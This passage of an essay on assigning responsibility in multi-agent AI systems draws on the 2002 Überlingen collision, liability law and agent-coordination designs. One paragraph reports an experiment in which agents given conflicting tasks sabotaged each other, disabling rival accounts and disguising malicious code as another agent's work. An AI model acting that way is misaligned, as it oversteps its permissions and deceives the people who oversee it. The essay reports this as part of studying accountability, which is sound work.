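| Time (UTC) | Controller in Zurich | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
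| 21:34:49 | Tells the Tupolev to descend | The commander orders a descent | |
| 21:34:56 | | TCAS: "climb, climb." The crew starts to descend | TCAS: "descend, descend." The crew obeys |
| 21:35:03 | Repeats the instruction | The crew keeps descending | |
| 21:35:10 | | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | Misses the Boeing's message | | The crew reports a TCAS descent |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS: "increase climb." The crew keeps descending | |
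| 21:35:32 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. The copilot, who had no official function on that flight, pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The copilot asked, "Descend?" Nielsen then repeated his instruction to descend and told them about traffic to their right, although the Boeing was approaching from the left. When TCAS issued an instruction to climb faster, the copilot mentioned it again, but the crew kept descending.

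Nielsen didn't know about the TCAS commands because the system didn't send them to the ground. He believed he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus. When the two Boeing pilots reported their descent, they spoke at the same time, which made the start of the message unintelligible, and a call from the Airbus drowned out the rest.

### What the recordings established

The investigators had flight data and voice recordings from both aircraft, the radio traffic, radar data, and data stored in the Tupolev's TCAS computer. From these, they established the order of the commands, what the crews said and how they moved the controls. The radio recordings alone would have been misleading, because they contained Nielsen's instruction and the Boeing's report but not the command to climb that the Tupolev's crew disregarded.

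Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, ran simulations with the data and found that the aircraft would have passed each other safely if both crews had followed their first TCAS commands. Developers had already designed a change to TCAS that would have reversed the commands when the Tupolev kept descending. With that change, the aircraft would have had enough vertical separation if the Boeing's crew had obeyed the reversal.

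Other facts were missing from the recordings. The backup radar system didn't save what it displayed, and no microphone recorded conversations around Nielsen's workstation. The BFU couldn't determine when Nielsen first looked at the paper strips that listed the approaching flights, or why the Tupolev's commander chose to descend. The commander may have trusted the controller more than TCAS, doubted that TCAS could override a controller, or not known that the other aircraft would receive the opposite command. His recorded words, "He is guiding us down," fit all three explanations.

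### How investigators and courts divided responsibility

German law barred the BFU from assigning blame, so its report lists causes. It gives two immediate ones: the controller, Nielsen, noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS command. Nielsen would have had to give his instruction a minute earlier to keep the required distance between the aircraft.

The BFU also found systemic causes. For years, Skyguide's management had tolerated leaving one controller to work alone at night. International and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual prohibited maneuvers against a TCAS command, but it also described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an aid when a crew had no contact with the ground.

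The BFU judged that the Boeing's crew had acted correctly, yet their descent was a but-for cause of the collision. If they had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed roughly 1,100 feet below them. An investigator who relied on the but-for test alone could have blamed the two pilots even though they did what the system required.

On September 4, 2007, the criminal court in Bülach, near Zurich, convicted four people who had not been directing any aircraft on the night of the collision. Swissinfo's *Four Skyguide employees found guilty* (2007) reports that three managers received suspended prison sentences of 12 months for negligent homicide, and that the leader of the maintenance project was fined 13,500 Swiss francs. The court acquitted four other employees, including, according to The Independent, the controller who had been on a break.

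The managers had blamed the controllers. The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision* quotes the judge rejecting the excuse that someone else could have prevented the disaster. AVweb's *Four Managers at Swiss ATC Facility Convicted of Manslaughter* adds his reasoning that any one of the managers could have averted the collision by ensuring that a second controller stayed on duty. The criminal court applied the same argument that Thompson makes against the excuse from alternative causes. In the vocabulary of voting rules, the judge's reasoning describes diffusion of responsibility rather than a responsibility gap.

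The verdict also fits neither the hierarchical nor the collective model. The managers on trial were middle managers, not the heads of Skyguide, and the court didn't treat all eight defendants alike. But suspended sentences and a fine are light penalties for 71 deaths, which is the disproportion Thompson describes. Skyguide's interim chief executive responded that the causes were primarily systemic, and the company compensated the families.

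Responsibility also extended beyond Skyguide. In 2006, a court in Constance held the German state responsible because Germany had never validly transferred control of the airspace to Switzerland (DW, *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision*, 2006).

Nielsen never stood trial. A man whose wife and two children had died in the crash stabbed him to death in early 2004, before the BFU published its report. The Irish Times described the later verdict as clearing his name. The BFU found fault with his work, but he was the person closest to a failure that many others had helped to create, and he was blamed years before his managers were.

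### Where the comparison with agents holds

Some agent teams, such as Claude Code's, have the same mixture of structures as the aircraft. If an orchestrator tells a payment agent to pay an invoice and a checking agent tells it directly to wait, the payment agent needs to know which instruction has priority. Without a clear rule, an investigator would have trouble showing that either paying or waiting breached the payment agent's role.

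After the collision, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise. The rule gives the peers priority over the center, which makes sense because the center may have older or less complete information. Nielsen's radar picture, for example, refreshed only every 12 seconds. The BFU also recommended work on sending TCAS commands to controllers automatically, which would address the lack of visibility that Solozobov identifies in orchestrators. A company could similarly copy direct messages between subagents to the orchestrator, although the orchestrator would still have to read them in time.

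The collision also shows the danger of judging a group as a unit. "The crew ignored TCAS" accurately describes what the Tupolev did, but it omits that the copilot had drawn attention to the command twice. A log of only the crew's final action would have hidden this. Similarly, if a checking agent warns about an account number and the group pays anyway, the record should preserve the warning. Otherwise, the investigator may try to repair the checking agent, even though it was the only one that worked.

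### Where the comparison fails

Eurocontrol could simulate the TCAS software, but nobody could test what the Tupolev's commander would have done if TCAS had issued its instruction seven seconds before the controller did. With agents, an investigator can rerun the decision with two conflicting instructions in the opposite order and see whether the outcome changes. The part of the problem that comes from not knowing who did what should therefore be easier to solve for agents than for people, provided that the company kept the records.

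The question of who must answer is harder. Thompson argues for personal responsibility partly because people take more care when they expect to answer for their mistakes. An agent has no money, career or liberty to lose. Developers can retrain it or switch it off, but this only repairs the system. Thompson argues that fines can deter an organization whether or not it counts as a moral agent, but fines work because people inside the organization bear the cost. A group of agents contains no such people, so responsibility has to extend to those who built, configured and supervised the system.

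Agents can also be less independent of one another than they appear. The court in Bülach found that a second controller could have prevented the collision, and the BFU recommended having at least two on active duty at all times. A second controller sees and remembers things independently of the first. A second agent assigned to check the first may not provide the same protection, because both may run on the same model and share its faults.

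Suppose each of two checking agents misses 20% of forged invoices. If their misses are independent, 4% of the forgeries get past both. If instead half of each agent's misses come from one type of forgery that their shared model never recognizes, and the rest are independent, about 11% get past both, nearly three times as many. When both agents miss a forgery, the log contains two clean reports, whether or not the misses have a shared cause.

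People can share faults as well. The Tupolev's pilots had all learned about TCAS without practicing in a simulator, and they relied on the same ambiguous manual. Both aircraft also carried the same version of TCAS, which lacked the change that would have reversed the commands. But identical models can share far more faults, because every copy has the same training and may fail on the same input for the same reason.

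When two agents miss a forgery because they run on the same model, dividing the blame for the loss equally between them counts one fault as two. An investigator can test whether the shared model was the cause by giving one agent a different model, keeping its instructions the same, and rerunning the case several times. If the new model usually catches the forgery, the decision to run both checks on one model helped to cause the loss, and the person who made that decision should explain it. If several unrelated models also miss the forgery, the fault is more likely to be in the instructions or the information the agents received.

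## Legal liability when several agents and companies are involved

A court can't order an agent to pay compensation, so anyone seeking it for an agent's mistake has to sue a person or a company. Finding the faulty agent helps, but the claimant also needs a legal rule that makes a person or company liable for the fault. Under some rules, the claimant can win without knowing which agent failed.

### What a claimant has to prove

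A claimant normally has to prove that they suffered a kind of harm the law compensates, that the defendant was at fault or supplied a defective product, and that the fault or defect caused the harm. Compensable harm is especially hard to prove in the forged invoice case, because courts compensate injuries and property damage more readily than purely financial losses. Someone who has lost only money often needs a contract with the defendant to recover it.

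Only a person or a company can be at fault, because the law doesn't treat a program as careless. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) analyze fault using the legal relationship between a principal and an agent, someone who agrees to act on the principal's behalf. Working mainly from US law, they describe two ways a principal can be at fault. Negligent selection is choosing an agent without reasonable checks, and negligent supervision is failing to monitor it. When an AI agent picks other agents for parts of a task, they expect claims against the principal to be for negligent supervision.

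Gabison and Xian also consider vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for an employee's wrongful act. This is harder to apply to software. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* points out that most laws on delegation assume both sides are legally recognized actors. Gabison and Xian accept that a program can't consent to the relationship. It also can't commit a legal wrong for which its principal would be liable. Claims for negligent selection and supervision avoid this problem because they are based on the company's own fault.

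A claimant usually has to prove that the provider didn't take reasonable care if the software counts as a service, but can usually rely on a defect instead if it counts as a product. According to Gabison and Xian, US courts treat whether software is a product or a service as a question of fact in each case.

A long chain of events complicates causation more than any other element of liability. *Acting with AI* (2026) compares a model that drafts an email, which the user reads before deciding whether to send it, with an agent told to book the cheapest flight. The agent may search several airlines and compare prices by itself, so the causal chain is longer, has more branches and is partly hidden.

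In a US civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose it is certain that an agent from one of three companies changed an account number, but the evidence implicates each company equally. The probability for each company is one in three, so the claims against all three would fail under the ordinary rule.

The three-yes vote is a different problem, because everyone knows how the agents voted but no single vote was necessary. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, covers a similar case. Three people carelessly lean on a parked car and push it down a mountain, when any two of them would have been enough. The Restatement treats all three as causes, so none can escape liability by arguing that the other two would have done the same damage.

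### One company or several

When one company runs an orchestrator and all its subagents, the claimant has only one defendant. The company is answerable for every agent, even if it doesn't know which one failed. It also holds all the records, so the claimant can get them through a single court order.

When peer agents come from several companies, each defendant can blame the others, and each may hold only part of the evidence. The customer that assembled the group may also be a defendant. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, which supplies software for screening job applicants, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent (Frankfurt Kurnit, *Agentic AI Part II*). The court didn't find Workday liable, but its decision suggests that a claimant may be able to sue the supplier as well as the company that used its software.

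Even when an orchestrator directs the work, there may not be a single defendant. Srinivasan, writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, describes an agent from one company that hands part of a task to a second company's agent, which calls a third company's. The first agent chooses its partners while it runs, so no person selected the combination. Srinivasan argues that this undermines several legal doctrines. Product law on component parts assumes that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, and vicarious liability assumes that a principal authorized the act. A court can hold several wrongdoers liable together, but it needs evidence of what each contributed.

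For the victim, the number of companies involved therefore matters more than whether the system has an orchestrator. Three peer agents from one vendor are legally simpler than an orchestrator that uses other companies' agents.

One option would be to make the orchestrator's company pay for all the harm the system causes. Gabison and Xian object that this gives the suppliers of subagents no incentive to improve them. The best reply is that the company can recover its costs from those suppliers or stop using them, which gives them an indirect incentive. That works only if the company can find out which subagent failed and has a contractual or other legal right to claim the money back.

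### When the cause can't be pinned down

Under joint and several liability, a claimant can collect the whole loss from any liable defendant. If two vendors are liable for the 40,000 euros and one is bankrupt, the claimant can collect the full amount from the other. If the court instead made each vendor liable for only half, the claimant would lose 20,000 euros. US states have different rules on this. California, for example, applies joint and several liability to economic losses but not to losses such as pain and suffering.

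Gabison and Xian expect courts to find the rule tempting in cases about groups of agents, because it avoids a dispute between experts over how much each agent contributed. But the rule doesn't create liability, so the claimant still has to establish that each defendant is liable.

Alternative liability helps when a victim can't prove which of several careless parties caused the injury. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired their shotguns toward a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could show that he hadn't caused the injury.

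The rule would fit the changed account number if all three companies had carelessly let their agents edit the supplier database, but not if only one had, because both hunters in *Summers* had been careless. The rule also doesn't help when the cause may lie outside the group of defendants. In one of the two histories that matched the orchestrator's log, a forger had tricked the company's own clerk into changing the record. A vendor could point to that possibility, and the company would have to rule it out.

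Courts can also infer carelessness from the harm itself. Gabison and Xian suggest that courts may do this when a system is too complex or opaque for the victim to explain, which would bring negligence close to liability without fault.

| Rule | What the claimant is spared | What the claimant still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | Dividing the harm among the defendants | That each defendant is liable |
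| Alternative liability | Showing which careless defendant caused the harm | That all were careless and one of them caused it |
| EU presumption when a defendant withholds evidence | Proving the defect | A plausible claim, the damage and, unless another presumption applies, causation |
| EU presumption for complex cases | Full proof of the defect, the causal link or both | That what the court is to presume is likely, and that proving it is excessively difficult |

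### The EU's new product liability rules

The presumptions in the table come from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It expressly covers software, including AI systems accessed through the cloud. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. A substantial modification after that date, including one made by a software update, can bring an older product under the new rules.

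The directive would not cover the loss from the forged invoice. It compensates only natural persons, for injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted data, and it excludes property used only for professional purposes. Under its preamble, purely financial loss doesn't by itself trigger liability. National law on contracts and negligence still applies to such losses.

A household example shows what the directive does for the people it covers. Suppose one agent forecasts the weather, another predicts when the residents will be home, and a third controls the boiler. Together they switch off the heating on a freezing night, and a pipe bursts and ruins the floor.

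If one company sold the three agents as a single product, the homeowner has a strong claim. A court must presume a defect when an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage, and switching off the heating in a hard frost may well count as such a malfunction. It must also presume causation when the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. The company can rebut both presumptions, but the homeowner doesn't have to show which agent made the error.

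The company is also liable if it built another firm's faulty forecasting agent into the product. If that agent made the whole product defective, the other firm is liable too, and the homeowner can claim the full amount from either. The company can't limit its liability in the homeowner's contract.

The homeowner's claim is weaker if they bought the agents separately and connected them. A manufacturer does not become responsible for another company's component merely by making the connection possible, not prohibiting it or recommending certain brands. Each company answers for its own product, and even an obvious malfunction of the group doesn't show whose product malfunctioned. The homeowner may still have a claim against the boiler agent's manufacturer, because a court has to consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people use with that agent. A boiler agent that lets a house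 freeze because of one bad forecast may be defective even if the forecast came from elsewhere.

In technically complex cases, a court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant would face excessive difficulty in proving them and shows that they are likely. The preamble mentions AI and adds that the claimant doesn't have to explain how the system works. The presumption lowers the standard of proof, but it doesn't obviously help when three products are equally suspect, since a one-in-three chance is hard to call likely. The directive also has no equivalent of *Summers v. Tice*, and its rule on joint liability applies only to companies that are already liable.

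### Getting the records

The directive also helps claimants obtain evidence. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can require the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. The defendant may have to compile new documents from its data or present the evidence in an understandable form, which would be useful for a trace of several hundred steps. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that its product was defective.

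These rules leave two gaps for a chain of agents. They don't govern disclosure by third parties, so a homeowner who sues only the boiler agent's manufacturer has to rely on national law to get the forecasting company's records. They also cover only evidence the defendant has, so a company that never recorded the messages between agents has no record of them to disclose, and it may not face the presumption for withholding evidence.

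The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, will require some companies to create the records. *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under *Article 19*, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and the Act sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use these systems (European Union, 2024).

None of this applies yet. *AI digital omnibus regulation has been published*, by the law firm Garrigues, explains that amendments in 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses, such as education and employment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces a further exception, under which most high-risk systems already on the market by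 the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly.

Software that pays suppliers' invoices would probably not be high-risk under the EU AI Act. For systems that are, Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't specifically require a record of every handoff. It sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems.

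The European Union's amended act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its AI models, tools or other components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Many free and open-source components are exempt. A company could satisfy this rule for subagents that it chose in advance, but it is hard to see how it could do so for an agent that its orchestrator found a second before using it.

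Logging duties can also affect a damages claim. The product liability directive's preamble treats the absence of legally required logging as a reason to presume a defect. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a provider could therefore lose a case partly because its high-risk system lacks logging.

### Whether handoff records should be compulsory

Srinivasan wants regulators to go further and require a record of every handoff, including which agent acted, its developer, its instructions and its output. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity, because even a complete record of its actions couldn't otherwise be traced to anyone. Without such records, Srinivasan argues, a victim could almost never prove which agent caused the harm, and a court would have no basis for dividing fault.

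In the Agent-Canary-Mas experiments, such records made the culprit much easier to identify. But they would not prove that anyone had been careless. Requiring such logs would also put customers' confidential messages into many more companies' files.

The best reply to Srinivasan is that victims can sometimes be compensated without a complete record of the handoffs. Srinivasan also proposes two rules that could allow this: legislators could make companies jointly liable, or presume that the developer of the orchestrating agent bears primary responsibility. Compulsory records are therefore easier to justify as a way to divide the cost between companies than as a condition for paying victims. Under the second rule, the developer would have a strong reason to keep records even if the law didn't require them.

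### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted as AB 316 and in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from raising the defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had noted in *AB 316* (2025) that AI systems can behave in ways their developers don't foresee, and that courts might struggle to apply rules based on foreseeability and blame.

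The section doesn't make anyone liable. The claimant still has to prove a case, and the defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Srinivasan complains that the law does not specify which of several companies loses the defense that its agent acted by itself. The text seems clear enough on that point, since it covers every defendant that developed, modified or used the AI. Each company can still argue that another company's agent caused the harm, and the section leaves open how to divide the loss.

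### The gap for model developers

The company that trained the underlying model may be the hardest to hold liable. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. Such a gap could arise in the forged invoice case. If both checking agents missed the forgery because they ran on the same model, its developer may be the only company able to correct the flaw. But the company that lost the money may have contracts only with the agents' vendors, and the developer can argue that it couldn't foresee how those vendors would use a general-purpose model.

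The EU directive narrows this gap for injuries and damaged property, because the manufacturer of a defective software component can be liable. But that manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the larger product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. A model developer would probably argue that the agent's prompt caused the defect.

An article in Lawfare gives the best reply to calls for wider developer liability. It argues that users should answer for risks they can understand, because an imperfect tool can still be useful and society may want developers to release it. Developers should tell users about a system's limitations, and users' accountability should grow with their ability to make an informed choice. This argument is persuasive if a vendor has told a customer that its agent misses one forged invoice in five and the customer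 still lets the agent pay large sums without review. It is much less persuasive if the developer could have found the flaw and the customer could not.

The political argument is unresolved in both the US and Europe. The White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, but *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt existing US law covers agents that go rogue. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) sees liability as a promising tool but thinks the law needs three changes first. By contrast, a Stanford white paper discussed in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) argues that autonomy alone shouldn't create a gap in responsibility.

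The EU withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in negligence claims, including some that the product liability rules don't cover. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses renewed calls for legislation after recent incidents with agents.

### The forged invoice in court

Suppose the company hired one provider to run the orchestrator and both subagents, and the provider promised in the contract to compare every invoice with the supplier's record before paying. If the account numbers differed, the provider broke its promise. The company can recover the 40,000 euros, subject to any limit in the contract, without showing which agent missed the difference.

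If the contract promised only reasonable care, the company would need evidence of carelessness beyond the missed forgery itself, such as the log entry in which the orchestrator queried the lookup agent only about whether the supplier was on file. If a forger had already tricked the company's clerk into changing the record, the numbers would have matched, and the provider may owe nothing. If the company ran the system itself, it has no provider to sue and must bear the loss unless it has a claim against a software supplier, its bank or an insurer.

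In the peer version, each agent belongs to a different vendor, and each vendor has probably promised only to do its own part. The company has to show which vendors broke their promises. The lookup vendor's contract might require it to report the supplier's details accurately, but only that vendor may know which account number its agent retrieved. The checking vendor's contract might require it to inspect the invoice, but the words "no problems" don't show whether it did.

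Suppose the company shows that the lookup and checking vendors both failed to do what they promised. Either vendor could argue that the payment would have gone out without its agent's vote. That argument fails under the Restatement's approach to the car on the mountain, and a court that applied joint liability could order either vendor to pay the full 40,000 euros. The payment vendor has a better defense, because its agent voted after the money had gone. If the court found the company 25% at fault for letting agents pay such a sum without review, and the law allowed a reduction for that, the company would recover 30,000 euros.

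### Sharing the cost afterwards

Once one vendor pays the victim, a second dispute usually begins over how to divide the cost. Suppose the checking vendor has paid the 30,000 euros and wants the lookup vendor to contribute. The court let the company collect from either vendor to protect the company, but that reason doesn't apply between the vendors, so they now need to know what each agent did. If the lookup agent ignored a mismatch in the data it had, its vendor may owe a large share. If the supplier's record showed no sign of a problem, the checking vendor may bear the whole cost.

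The EU directive lets a company that has compensated a victim seek money from the other liable companies under national law. A manufacturer can agree in advance to give up this right against a small software company whose component it uses. The waiver doesn't reduce the victim's compensation, but the manufacturer then pays for the software company's mistakes and has to find the faulty component to avoid paying again.

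These claims between companies can fail because the evidence may be deleted before it is needed. An injured person has three years to sue under the directive, counted from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months. A company could therefore compensate a victim in the third year, after its partner had lawfully deleted the only record of which agent was at fault.

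## Assigning responsibility before a system runs

If nobody assigned an agent to compare account numbers, a company that sues a vendor two years after a bad payment will struggle to prove that the vendor's agent should have done so. Designers can prevent this by deciding in advance which agent does each part of the work, which agent checks it and which person is responsible for it. The extra checks slow the system down, which tempts designers to let the agents divide the work themselves.

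### Agents that organize themselves

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, which Cursor published in January 2026, Lin reports that the coding-tool company gave its agents equal status and a shared file where they claimed tasks and updated their progress. An agent had to lock the file before claiming a task, so that two agents couldn't take the same one. But agents held locks too long, failed to release them or changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

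Cursor then dropped the locks and rejected an agent's edit if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a hard problem or for building something from start to finish. A shared task list records which agent has claimed each task, but it doesn't make agents claim the difficult ones.

Cursor had more success after it separated the roles. Planners create tasks and can start sub-planners for parts of the project. Workers complete one task at a time without coordinating with each other, and a judge decides after each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of workers could then share one codebase, and in one project the agents wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts, but removed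 it because it created more bottlenecks than it solved. The integrator might have been useful to someone investigating an error, since its approvals would have been in one place.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more direct test of hierarchy. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. One prompt told them to form teams, another prescribed the types of team, and a third made one agent the CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference, and the games were bad under all three. Calling an agent the CEO may change less than giving planners and workers different jobs, as Cursor did.

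The choice of model mattered more. In the 80-agent runs, agents using the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 submitted 876 and 980 sets of changes, but few made it into the shared code. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of theirs in, largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high success rate with substantial work on shared files. When agents keep to their own files, it is easy to find the author of a file, but a fault in how two files work together may have no obvious owner.

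Assignments can also conflict. In another experiment, Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, agents began to sabotage their rivals. Some disabled the others' accounts, and some disguised malicious code as another agent's work. A signed log of file changes would help expose that disguise. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, while in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or didn't end. If this happened in a company, the agents would have caused the damage, but the person who gave them incompatible jobs would be the most accountable.

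Agents without a hierarchy do better when their tasks are independent. In Anthropic's tests, a group of 45 such agents found 266 software vulnerabilities. They shared a forum, and a separate arbiter ruled on each finding. If one agent missed a bug, the others could still do their work. Assigning responsibility in advance matters more when agents depend on each other's results, as they do in the invoice case.

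### Commitment records between peers

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, keep the peer structure but make each handoff an explicit agreement. When agent *i* (the delegator) asks agent *j* (the delegatee) to do something, it creates a commitment record:

*C*ᵢ→ⱼ = ⟨*d*, *s*, *ρ*⟩

Here *d* describes the job, *s* is the current state of the commitment, and *ρ* lists what each agent is responsible for in that state. The description contains an identifier, a version number, the names of both agents, the requested outcome and the terms. The terms include the condition for starting, the criterion for completion, the delegatee's permissions and budget, and the timing.

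A commitment is always in one of nine states:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Requested | The delegator has made a proposal, and the delegatee owes nothing yet |
| Agreed | The delegatee has accepted, but the condition for starting may not hold yet |
| Detached | The condition for starting holds, so the delegatee must now do the work |
| Executing | The delegatee has started and reported progress |
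| Discharged | The delegator has verified that the result meets the completion criterion |
| Violated | The delegator has verified that the delegatee missed a due outcome or broke a constraint |
| Cancelled | The delegator has ended the commitment before verified completion |
| Released | The delegator has freed the delegatee without recording a violation |
| Expired | Time ran out before the agents resolved the commitment |

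The delegatee becomes responsible when it accepts. The delegator is responsible from when it makes the request until the delegatee declines or the commitment ends. During that time, the delegator has to monitor the work, check the result and step in if something goes wrong, for example by finding a replacement. An agent that passes on part of its task is still responsible to its own delegator for the whole task.

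The agents can change the terms only by agreeing on a new version. The software also blocks actions that don't fit the current state, such as starting work on a request that nobody has accepted. No agent sees the whole network of commitments, and unrelated commitments have no common order, so an investigator would still have to combine the records.

Nguyen and colleagues tested teams of 16 agents and divided the tools so that no agent could finish a task alone. On Claw-Eval, a set of practical tasks that includes deliberate failures, their mechanism scored 72.8 with GPT-5.4, while AgentVerse, the best of ten other systems, scored 66.5. With a much smaller model, the scores were 63.0 and 44.3. Some of the other systems were faster in small teams but slowed down more as the teams grew.

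The delegator's continuing duty seems to matter, because the score fell from 72.8 to 60.4 when the researchers removed it. Removing the delegatee's explicit duty lowered the score to 50.4. The best version first gave the task to all the agents, and the score fell to 61.5 when the researchers gave it only to the most suitable one. A company that wants one agent to be responsible for the whole job may therefore have to accept worse results.

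### What the "Responsibility" score measures

Nguyen and colleagues also give their mechanism a "Responsibility" score of 82.8, compared with 72.6 for AgentVerse. The score is the average of four percentages:

- the share of explicit errors from tools or the environment that an agent reported (100.0%)
- the share of those errors after which an agent changed what it was doing (99.0%)
- the share of those changes that resolved or got around the error (67.0%)
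- the average completion score for the tasks (65.4%)

The Responsibility score measures how well agents report, monitor and repair failures during a run, not whether an investigator can find the cause afterwards. In the forged invoice case, every tool could have worked perfectly while the agents paid the forger, leaving no tool failures for the first three measures to count. Nguyen and colleagues found that systems with higher Responsibility scores did better on the tasks, but part of that link exists because task completion makes up a quarter of the score.

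They did run a separate test of failure attribution on Who&When. With GPT-5.4, their monitor scored 66.3 for naming the faulty agent, and the best other method scored 55.6. They gave no result for GPT-5.4 without the mechanism, so the model may explain much of the gain. The failed runs also came from other systems, which had no commitment records, so the test can't show whether such records help an investigator.

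Records of commitments would probably help, as similar records did in the Agent-Canary-Mas experiments. But the delegator decides whether a commitment counts as discharged, so the record, like a task ledger, can list a job as complete even if nobody did it well.

### A thousand agents with one lead

Anthropic has used a single lead for a much larger team. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) describes how one lead and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The lead had instructions to split up the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers had instructions to ask the lead if a task was unclear. The agents had to work out the rest of their organization themselves.

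The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work. Each agent also had its own branch in Git, a system that tracks changes to files, and submitted its proofs to a shared main branch, where a grader checked them. Someone investigating a bad proof could therefore find out which agent had claimed the task and what that agent had written.

Shared records of this kind seem necessary at this scale. In an earlier project to prove the same theorem, the first attempts failed because agents lost track of the work and duplicated it (Columbia DAPLab, 2026). The earlier team succeeded after it got a shared graph of which statements depended on which others, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that the agents used it to decide what to prove next. The later team succeeded with an ordinary database, though it also had a newer model and 47 results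 from the earlier proof.

The lead can't have supervised the helpers closely. Even if it had divided the 28.7 hours equally among them, each would have received only about 103 seconds of its attention. This was acceptable because a computer can check every step of a proof and would reject a false one from a careless helper. But no program can check in the same way whether an invoice is genuine.

### Passing liability along a chain

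In management research, the span of control is the number of workers one manager can supervise. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) apply this idea to orchestrators in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They warn that a central orchestrator can become a bottleneck and that the whole system depends on it. They prefer markets in which agents bid for tasks and the contracts between agents determine liability.

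Suppose a payment agent hires a checking agent, which hires a lookup agent. The checking agent has to verify the lookup agent's work and send the payment agent a signed report of the verification. If the lookup agent's mistake causes a loss, the payment agent's side claims from the checking agent's side, which is liable even though its subcontractor made the mistake. The checking agent's side can then claim from the lookup agent's side. In practice, these claims would be between companies, although Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that agents put down a deposit that they lose if their work proves bad.

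A valid signature doesn't make a careless report correct, so the payment agent also has to trust the checking agent's competence. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an independent body certify how each agent monitors its subcontractors. They also want agents to delegate a task only if someone can verify the result, and otherwise to split it into smaller tasks. Under this rule, an agent would have to split "check this invoice" into tasks such as "report the account number on the supplier's record", which someone can verify.

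In a long chain, the user can't be expected to know who did what. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. A company that accepts liability for strangers' agents will presumably charge for the risk, and a system that stops to ask a person has to wait for an answer.

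Verification also takes time and computing power. Tomašev and colleagues would let simple, low-risk tasks skip most of the process, but they worry that agents competing on price will skip necessary checks too. They want some checks, such as those on financial transactions, to be compulsory. This is a proposal, so it is still unknown how much time and computing power verification would take.

### Naming the people who answer

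Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism doesn't replace human accountability. A company also has to record which person answers for each agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes keeping this ownership separate from the agent's permissions. Ownership ties an agent to a responsible person, while delegation gives the agent a particular permission for a limited time, which the owner can cut short. The separation is useful because an owner should still have to answer for a payment the agent made on Thursday, even if its permission to make payments ended on Friday.

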